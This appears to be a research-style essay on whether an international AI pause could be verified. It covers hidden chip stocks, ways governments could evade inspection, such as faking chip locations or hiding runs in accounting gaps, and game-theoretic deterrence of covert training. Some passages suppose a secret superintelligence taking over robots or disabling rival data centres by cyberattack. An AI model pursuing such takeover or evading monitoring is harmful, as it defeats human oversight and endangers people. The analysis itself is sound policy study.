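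More sites mean more chances of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that the other side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given site and that the chances are independent. With 20 sites, holding 100,000 chips, it would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 200 sites, holding a million chips, the chance would be 87 per cent. A government that needs only a small stock could also do without most of the staff, so it would be much safer than these two figures might imply.

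Scher and Thiergart also argue that data centres are a poor target for inspection because most of them have nothing to do with AI. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of the industry's electricity went to other work, and some of the buildings house classified government networks that no state would willingly open to inspectors. Inspectors could instead watch the factories that make the chips, of which there are fewer than 20.

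Each method of tracking chips has gaps. Sales records show who bought a chip, but not who has it after an illegal resale. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave, but this does not reveal chips in undeclared buildings. Barnett also expects states to resist inspections of military sites, even those with no forbidden hardware. Servers at known places could locate future chips by exchanging signals with them, because the response time limits how far away a chip can be. But each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

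New chips are easier to track than old ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. An undeclared factory would need all of these supplies or substitutes for them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and for the next few years. It would become feasible if much simpler chips were enough, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Barnett raises the possibility of a manufacturing method that needs no giant factories but thinks it unlikely soon, because new chip processes have historically taken decades to mature.

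Undeclared factories therefore look like the biggest weakness in the premise that inspectors can control chip production. If inspectors do gain that control, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, a government can add to its hidden chips only by stealing from the legal supply.

These calculations leave out ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that a developer would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. Not even the Chinese government could enlist that many machines secretly. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. This argument is convincing for today's algorithms, but an algorithm that needed a thousand times less compute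 would require only 0.005 to 0.01 per cent of the world's phones and computers, if it could run on them at all.

### Forbidden work on declared chips

A government with few hidden chips might still misuse the ones it has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent this. They would work inside the data centres, watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Unlike searching for hidden buildings, monitoring declared chips does not become much harder as dangerous training runs get smaller, because the inspectors already know where every declared chip is.

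*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is more cautious about the equipment. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three technical layers use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Several of the technical devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and an efficient algorithm might need less.

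Small accounting errors can hide a lot of computing power when the declared stock is large. If a country declared 50 million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work these did, the unexplained 1 per cent would equal the output of 500,000 chips, the size of the covert stock in the Plan A scenario. Repairs, idle time and measurement errors could explain a gap of this size, but so could a secret run. Switching chips off is the surest way to close the gap, but Barnett points out that a country would then lose the economic benefit of the AI systems it is still allowed to use.

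### Washington and Beijing compared

Hiding computing power would be harder for one government than for the other. Plan A's interval covers only a Chinese effort, because its scenario assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries try to thwart it when they have reason to. Beijing would also want to know how many chips Washington could hide.

Washington has far more chips than Beijing. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Beijing could not hide those, which leaves about 1.8 million in China. To hide 500,000 today, it would have to withhold more than a quarter of them. The same number is only about 3 per cent of the roughly 17 million H100-equivalents outside China's reach, most of which are open to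 American users, so Washington could explain away the gap in an inventory much more easily.

China could probably hide computing power more easily than the United States could. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Chinese state is good at directing companies and allocating land and power, but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military-linked work. The American government has the opposite strengths. Private companies own American laboratories and data centres, and courts and Congress can obstruct a president's plans. A secret programme that took half a million chips from listed companies would have to stay hidden from shareholders, journalists and local planning authorities. However, the United States does run large classified programmes and already has military data centres that Chinese inspectors would struggle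 to enter.

The records available for checking each country also differ. Nvidia and TSMC have sold most of the world's AI chips, so Beijing would have to check American declarations against the sales records of an American company and a Taiwanese one. Washington can already see from Nvidia's sales how many chips China bought legally, about 460,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count. It knows less about chips made in China. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei and its smaller competitors have produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. That range is wider than the covert stock in the Plan A scenario, although part of it comes from uncertainty about how to convert Chinese chips into H100-equivalents.

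Chinese production is still limited. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older article, describes the Chinese manufacturer SMIC as far behind TSMC, with lower yields and worse performance. As SMIC improves, more of China's chips will come from factories whose past output Washington can't check against US companies' records. From the first day of an agreement, auditors inside SMIC's factories could count the chips that leave, but they would have to reconstruct earlier output from Chinese documents.

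### How far the declarations can be trusted

Friedman objects that even Plan A's "trustless" agreement would require the parties to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, among other things. They would also have to agree on which chips count and what counts as evidence, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He notes that Plan A needs declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, while its own assessment lists core verification work that has not started or is behind schedule.

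He is right about the initial declaration, which is the hardest part to correct later. Inspectors can replace a faulty sensor, but chips that a government leaves out of the declaration may stay undeclared for as long as the agreement lasts. The technical studies do not resolve this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not modelled how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

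Declarations would still be useful, because a government that lies about chips from Nvidia or TSMC risks having someone else's records contradict it, and a single undeclared chip found in the wrong place would expose the lie. Declarations therefore require the least trust for chips with records abroad, more for chips a country made itself, and the most for smuggled chips, which may have no honest record anywhere. Washington would have to trust Beijing more about domestic and smuggled chips, while Beijing would have to trust that Washington had not influenced the companies whose records it was reading.

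No published figure settles how much either government could hide. The top of Plan A's interval is 14 times the bottom, and Plan A says its own team members had different intuitions about covert projects. The estimates also depend on one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk uses Epoch's data, as do Koopmanschap and Barten, and both smuggling estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that between 20,000 and 800,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

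Neither government could hide ten million H100-equivalents today, because that would be half of everything Epoch has counted. China could plausibly hide several hundred thousand, given the smuggling figures, and a hidden stock of that size is hard to rule out for the United States because its total stock is so large. Ten thousand is so far below every estimate's margin of error that neither government could prove to the other that it wasn't hiding that many.

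## How much computing power a secret system would need

Hidden chips endanger the agreement only if a government has enough of them to train and run a superintelligence, and enough for that superintelligence to make a difference when the rival's declared chips may outnumber the hidden ones by hundreds to one. A government that met only the first condition might have a working superintelligence, but so few copies that a rival using the same algorithm on its declared chips could soon overwhelm them.

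### Training and running

Developers measure training in FLOP, arithmetic operations such as one addition or multiplication. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of them per second. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At that rate, the 500,000 chips of the covert project in Plan A would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷ in 100 days, and 10,000 chips about 10²⁶.

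Figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) imply that developers trained the leading models of 2025 with roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither government could rule out that the other had hidden 10,000 chips, which could repeat the largest of those runs in about three months. But the models of 2025 were not superintelligent, and nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. If the shared algorithm needs 10²⁶ FLOP, half a million chips could finish training in two days. At 10²⁸ FLOP they would take half a year, and at 10³⁰, about 49 years.

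Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can then run on a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of a dangerous model rather than try to contain it afterwards. Once a government has trained such a model and the other side knows about it, the government might be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has.

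This gap between the compute needed for training and for running is a feature of current methods and may narrow. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get some of their ability from extra compute when used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to using about ten times more compute in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. A secret project could use this approach to save training time, but each copy would then occupy more chips.

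### How fast the requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods and prepare better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and express it as a ratio. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to match an old one, the gain is 10. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function *f(C)*, where the new method with compute *C/f(C)* performs as well as the old one with *C*, so the gain can differ between small and large training runs.

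Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. Researchers can pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and release date. Both methods are short of data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and the tests soon become too easy for new models. Published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300 times less compute per year.

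Several well-known estimates fall near the bottom of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three of them, including the halving every eight months that RAND also reports and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three imply that the compute required falls by a factor of about three or four each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster decline, using models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average falls by a factor of about 60. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

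Epoch's analyst estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but says the guess might change from day to day. The analyst also finds the number odd, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs do not look that different.

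The rate matters a great deal for a government whose hidden stock never grows. Suppose that training a superintelligence in an acceptable time takes *R* chips today, that the government has *H*, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The hidden stock becomes sufficient after log(*R/H*) / log(*r*) years. If the algorithm needs 50 million chips and the government has hidden 500,000, it is short by a factor of 100:

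| Shortfall today | Falling 3× a year | Falling 10× a year | Falling 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000× | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

A government could shorten these times by training for longer. A run of 500 days instead of 100 would cut the shortfall by a factor of five.

The last column is probably too pessimistic for a system that nobody has built. MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how little computing power later developers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Latecomers need less because they can train a small model on a large one's answers. In an early case that Epoch describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The first government to train a superintelligence would have no existing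 one to learn from. It could perhaps use weaker systems that the agreement allows, if it could collect enough of their answers without the inspectors noticing.

The lower rates may be out of date, since much of the evidence for them ends in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the estimates it collected also do not fully capture improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model further skills, including how to reason. Companies publish too little about the compute they use for this stage to establish a trend. MIRI's figures come from newer models and include post-training, which may partly explain why they are so much higher. A government would therefore be unwise to plan on a factor of three.

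### The dispute over an efficient algorithm

All these rates describe improvements to the current kind of AI. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a different kind to replace it. He believes large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. His evidence for such a core is the human brain, whose design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome. Yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets without further changes to it.

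Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this new kind would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. He expects getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could build one, and knowing where the big data centres are would help governments only marginally. One hidden H100 would be enough for a secret system, and neither government could ever show that it had no hidden H100s.

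The obvious objection is that researchers have thought about brain-like designs for decades without success. In the online discussion of Plan A, one reply to a question about such designs was that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than the leading systems have been rare. Byrnes concedes that they are unusual but points to exceptions, such as nuclear chain reactions and wheels on suitcases. The brain proves that some physical system can learn this well on very little energy, but not that a graphics card can do the same. When the discovery might come is also uncertain. Byrnes says "probably 5–25 years" and adds that nobody really knows.

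Gundlach and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence against expecting a low-compute route. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the past decade's progress came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from LSTMs (the older type of network that transformers replaced), accounted for a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency at this small scale. The total was still below 100-fold when they included published estimates for the improvements they could not test.

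They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million adjustable numbers, and compared how each type improved with more compute. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352 for the change from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7. This brings the overall total to 3,360, much closer to 22,000 but still short of it. If the extrapolation holds, most of the measured progress came from two changes that help mainly in very large training runs, and developers with little compute gained far less than the headline rate.

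Epoch calls this a heroic extrapolation because it extends the trend to about 100,000 times more computing power than the largest experiments used. The experiments also leave out the effect of better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design and training data by switching from GPT-2's design to that of the recent model OLMo-2, and from a 2019 collection of web pages to a much larger and better filtered one from 2025. On what they call a naive reading of the result, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. If so, a government that received a shared algorithm would also need the data or the skill to prepare it, though some of the best collections are public.

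Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, their result is much more reassuring about private groups than about governments. A "small" run in their study uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and they extend the trend to a 2023 budget of about 10²² FLOP. Ten thousand hidden chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so a government with that many would also get the large-scale gains. It would still lag behind a rival with more chips, perhaps by more than the difference in chip numbers suggests. That lag matters for the relative test, but it doesn't affect whether the government can build the system at all.

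A hidden stock may also be enough for research. In *Compute Requirements*, Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute the experiments behind each one used. The transformer needed about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its inventors trained every model on a single machine with eight chips. Nine innovations used almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

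Barnett estimated that limiting every project to eight H100s would have prevented only about half of these discoveries, as would a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. The study counts only published experiments, so the total compute used, including failed attempts, was higher. It also leaves out the secret work of the leading companies. The requirements are rising, however, and on current trends the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A covert project with 500,000 H100s could run hundreds of experiments of that size at once.

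The transformer shows how Barnett's result fits with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Its inventors needed very little compute to find it, but the large gains came only when developers used it in huge training runs. A limit on chips may therefore make an efficient algorithm hard for small groups to use without preventing its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues add that a team with few chips could miss some methods, because these might look worse than existing ones in small experiments and prove better only at scale. Two governments that already share the algorithm no longer face that problem.

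### The decade estimate in Plan A

*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's claim that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This claim rests mainly on the relative test. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development in 2029, some 200 times as many as the covert project has. The AI Futures Project also says that such a project would have roughly one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement.

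The estimate depends on several other conditions:

- Few new methods reach the covert team, because the declared companies improve their models mainly by adding chips.
- The team cannot use the genius-level AI systems in the declared data centres for its own research, since monitors would notice.
- The agreement starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding. The AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more worrying if governments begin later.

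In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute slows both. This offers some support for the idea that a covert team with a fixed stock of chips would fall behind in both, unless it could copy the work of others. A covert team would hope for AI systems that improve their own software ever faster without extra chips, but the model assumes this won't happen.

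The AI Futures Project estimates about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project builds AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens by then. A project lasting a decade might run out of working hardware. One participant in the discussion thought most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so the team would need new ones.

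None of this applies to a shared algorithm. In Plan A, the covert team spends most of the decade on research, which is slow with so few chips. If both governments already have the algorithm, that research is done, and the team only needs time to train the system and use it. For an algorithm that needs 10²⁸ FLOP, training would take half a year. The decade is therefore a sensible estimate only if nobody has found an efficient algorithm.

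### How many copies the hidden chips could run

After training, the same 500,000 chips could run copies of the system. The number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs, which can be roughly estimated by comparison with the human brain. The post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper limit on what an AI would need to think as well and as fast as a person. It starts from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which puts the number of signals crossing the connections between brain cells at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second. The post lowers the top of this range to 10¹⁴ and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. Other published estimates go as high as 10²¹.

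Since an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 500,000 of them perform 5 × 10²⁰. Real programs use only part of a chip's capacity, so the last column assumes 30 per cent:

| FLOP per second for one human-speed worker | Copies at full capacity | Copies at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 5 million | 1.5 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 10²¹ | none | none |

The number of workers ranges from zero to the population of a large city. The upper rows are more relevant here because the bottom rows are hard to reconcile with an algorithm efficient enough to cause this problem. Copies also work all 168 hours of the week, so 150,000 of them would work as many hours as 630,000 people with 40-hour jobs.

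An estimate based only on arithmetic may overstate how many copies the chips could run. One critic of the hardware post accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ signals but objected that brain activity is very sparse and that ordinary chips handle such activity quite differently. Memory could be a tighter limit. If each copy had to store one byte for each of 10¹⁴ connections, it would need 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy would occupy 1,250 chips, and the whole stock would support only 400 copies. Copies with the same weights could share much of that memory, though less if each learned different things on the job.

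The number of copies could also grow without new chips. If the copies improved their own software so that each needed half the compute, the government could run twice as many. Whether this process would speed up or die out depends on the return to research effort. In the models that Epoch discusses, a return above 1 leads to explosive progress, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. A fixed stock of chips would soon limit any progress that depends on ever larger training runs.

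### What the copies could do unseen

A hidden workforce of 150,000 could write software, search for security flaws, analyse intelligence, plan operations and design weapons inside the buildings that already hold the chips. Building the weapons would be harder to hide, because factories, test ranges, robots and drone fleets need space, materials and workers, and satellites can photograph many of them. One participant in the Plan A discussion therefore argued that a secret superintelligence would not necessarily be catastrophic. Unless it could create an invincible army in a basement, the participant said, the government would have to build robots to build more robots, and in a world without advanced robotics the other side would probably notice and bomb the sites.

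By the late 2030s, however, Plan A's world is full of robots and advanced data centres. The same participant thought that this makes a covert project more dangerous, because a secret AI could try to take over existing machines instead of building its own. Another participant argued nearly the opposite, that 100,000 hidden chips give a government little advantage in Plan A but might give it a large one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Both arguments are reasonable, since the declared chips could be used to defend against a secret AI or could be taken over by it.

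The rival's declared chips are a strong defence only if it can use them in time. Suppose Beijing secretly runs its copies on 500,000 chips for six months, and Washington then runs the same algorithm on 100 million declared chips. With 200 times as many copies, Washington could match Beijing's six months of work in less than a day if the work divides neatly among them. It would take longer than that, because Washington would first have to train its system and many tasks have to happen in sequence. Still, a government with so few chips could not expect to win by doing more work than its rival. It would have to use its head start to stop the rival from catching up, for example with a cyberattack that disables the declared data centres. Preparing such an attack would mostly involve writing and testing code, and would require no factory.

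## Whether monitoring can deter a secret run

A government considering a secret run would have to ask how likely the other side is to discover it in time to respond. Monitoring can deter without catching every secret run, but it has to make a secret run less attractive than keeping the agreement, while imposing only burdens that both governments are willing to accept.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these two requirements in one model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses Plan A as the main example and asks how long two rivals can keep up a pause in AI development when either could continue in secret. The model assumes that a cheating government still has research to do, so it needs some adapting before it applies to two governments that already share a finished algorithm.

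### Four outcomes

In the model, two governments have agreed to pause, and each decides whether to comply or to advance in secret. Each government has four possible payoffs:

- *C* (cooperation), if both refrain.
- *T* (breakout), if it advances and the other side doesn't answer in time.
- *R* (contested race), if both advance.
- *S* (waiting), if it refrains while the other side advances.

Gan builds these payoffs from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to a government. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two sides share equally unless one of them breaks out and takes it all. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 per cent if neither side advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

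| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (*T*) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation (*C*) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Contested race (*R*) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (*S*) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Payoffs in this order, *T* > *C* > *R* > *S*, make a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. If Beijing refrains, Washington gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by refraining. If Beijing advances, Washington gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by waiting. Washington does better by advancing in both cases, and so does Beijing, so they end up with 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5. A promise alone changes nothing here. (A government that preferred mutual restraint even to a successful breakout would have different payoffs and might need no watching.)

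### How much monitoring deters

Gan measures monitoring by its intensity *m*, the average number of findings per month it would produce during a secret run. The response window *w* is the number of months in which a finding still helps. If a finding arrives within the window, the other side resumes its own programme and the cheater gets only *R*. Otherwise, the cheater gets *T*.

Arms control officials have long used a similar test. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and according to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the treaty contained the measures needed to detect "any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately". Gan quantifies what counts as "in time".

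Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within the window is *e*⁻ᵐʷ. A government that expects its rival to comply will comply too if *C* is at least as good as the gamble:

*C* ≥ *e*⁻ᵐʷ × *T* + (1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ) × *R*

Subtracting *R* from both sides and taking logarithms gives the minimum intensity that deters:

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

The number *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With Gan's payoffs, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, monitoring has to produce at least 0.032 findings per month to deter a breakout, or about one every 31 months on average.

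Monitoring also costs money. Each country pays *ηm*, where *η* is the cost of one unit of intensity, and it signs only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as the race it would otherwise face. This sets a maximum:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

Gan sets *η* at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. An agreement is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum rate needed to deter a secret run, which requires a response window of at least *ηξ*/(*C* − *R*), or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter would cost more than the agreement is worth. Even with a longer window, the two governments might still race, because there is still an equilibrium in which each races because it expects the other to.

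At the minimum intensity, a secret run has only a 32 per cent chance of discovery within the window, but that is enough to deter it. Ticket inspections work on the same principle. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) shows that a passenger on Munich's public transport has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to arms control. A state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below *b*/(*b* + *d*), where *d* is what it gains from undetected cheating and *b* is what it loses if caught. In Gan's example, the cheater stands to gain 0.7 and lose 1.5, so the maximum chance of escape is 68 per cent, which matches Gan's result. The required detection rate is low because the example assumes that the cheater has about twice as much to lose as to gain.

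The same figure means that a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The agreement holds because cheating does not look worth the risk, but a government that miscalculated or liked to gamble would probably get away with it. Stronger monitoring soon costs more than each country gains from cooperation. To reduce the chance of success to *β* over a window of *w* months, the two sides need a monitoring intensity of ln(1/*β*)/*w*. For a 10 per cent chance over 12 months, that is 0.19 findings per month, which costs each country 5.2, compared with a total gain of 1.5. Even if both spent that entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

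Monitoring at this level does little to reassure anyone either. According to a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the two purposes of verification, deterring violations and building confidence, can conflict. Suppose Washington initially thinks Beijing is as likely to be cheating as complying. After 12 months without a finding, its confidence in Beijing's promise, *q*, should rise only from 50 to 59 per cent, because monitors would usually have found nothing even if there had been a secret run.

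A low *q* makes deterrence harder. Gan's condition assumes that each government expects the other to comply. A government that doubts this must also consider the risk of waiting while its rival advances. If both sides face the same chance of detection, adding that risk to Gan's model raises the chance needed for deterrence from 32 to 33 per cent when *q* is 90 per cent, to 42 per cent when *q* is 50 per cent, and to 74 per cent when *q* is 10 per cent. Better monitoring can therefore make up for mild doubt much more easily than for deep suspicion. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, likewise concludes that verification need not be perfect, and that each side needs less confidence as cooperation becomes more attractive relative to a race.

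### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, but this help fades as the gap closes, and the follower's own research is slower. The leader would therefore have 12 months to respond to a secret run by the follower. Gan also uses 12 months for a secret run by the leader, but that figure is an assumption.

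Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a project that started a year later would work twice as fast. The follower could then reach the leader's frozen level sooner, even though the visible gap has not changed since the first day. The "clock" in the paper's title refers to this effect.

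| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but the window passes its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

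That date depends heavily on the inputs. Support for the agreement ends at month 10.9 if a government needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If monitoring costs half as much, support lasts until month 31.8, too late for a breakout to succeed before a 36-month pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Gan finds that support would last until month 25.5 if the two countries committed to the same safety research and verified it. Cooperation would then be safer and therefore more valuable, so they would pay for more monitoring.

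Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen level, which is a strong assumption. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower advances is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Passing the leader is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead for something lasting, such as an attack.

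### Two governments at the same level

Sharing the algorithm removes the gap that gave the leader its 12 months. If both countries have paused at the same level, a secret run puts the cheater ahead immediately. If just passing the rival is decisive, then *w* is zero, *ξ*/*w* is infinite, and no finite amount of monitoring can deter a secret run.

Gan therefore also considers breakouts that require a lead of a certain size. Let *Δ* be the number of months that a full-speed project would need to build a decisive lead if it started on the first day of the pause. Because research speed doubles every year, a project of the same size that starts *d* months into the pause needs less time:

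*w*(*d*) = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(*Δ*/12) − 1)/2^(*d*/12)]

| Lead that is decisive (*Δ*) | Window at the start | Window at month 12 | Window at month 24 | Support lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merely passing the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | never starts |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 | never starts |
| 9 months | 9.0 | 5.08 | 2.72 | month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 7.02 | 3.86 | month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 | 11.24 | 6.52 | month 22.8 |

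In the last row, the secret project has to advance from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Even then, the agreement lasts less than two years.

Nobody knows which row is right. A small project would probably need to do more than pass a rival that has 200 times as many chips, but it would not need a 12-month lead if it had a superintelligence that could disable the rival's data centres.

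### A small covert project

In the table for equal countries, Gan assumes that the cheater's secret project is as large as the rival's whole research programme. A covert project would be much smaller, so the following figures extend Gan's formulas to that case. They are not results from the paper.

In the Plan A scenario, the covert project has about 1/200 of the compute that the declared companies use for research. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, the project starts at √(1/200), or 0.0707, of their speed, which is about 14 times slower. Suppose a breakout requires as much progress as a full-speed project makes in its first 12 months. If the covert project's compute grows as fast as declared compute, its research speed doubles every year, as the declared companies' does. After *n* years it has made 0.0707 × (2ⁿ − 1) of the required progress. This fraction reaches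 1 after 3.9 years, so the response window is about 47 months instead of 12.

If the hidden stock doesn't grow, the project's research speed stays the same and the window is about 20 years. This case may be more realistic if inspectors control chip production. A fixed stock also stops Gan's clock, provided the team's methods don't improve. If the stock grows, the clock keeps running. The window is then about 26 months for a run that starts two years into the pause, and it falls below the critical 6.89 months after 58 months.

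This is good news for Plan A, and it fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade. That the two results match is weak evidence, however, because both start from the same ratio of hidden to declared chips. A small project is also harder to find. With a 47-month window, both countries would still accept the agreement if each unit of monitoring cost up to 184, almost seven times Gan's figure. We can't tell whether finding a few hundred thousand scattered chips would cost more than that, because *η* doesn't correspond to any real budget.

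All of this assumes that the covert team still has research to do. With a shared algorithm it only has to train the system, which would take 500,000 chips about six months at 10²⁸ FLOP and two days at 10²⁶. If the result is decisive as soon as training ends, these times are the response windows. For comparison, each country's gain from cooperation is 1.5:

| Secret project | Response window | Findings per month needed to deter | Cost to each country |
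|---|---|---|---|
| Research at the rival's full speed | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| Research with 1/200 of the compute, growing | 47 months | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| Research with 1/200 of the compute, fixed | about 20 years | 0.0016 | 0.04 |
| Shared algorithm that needs 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 months | 0.064 | 1.7 |
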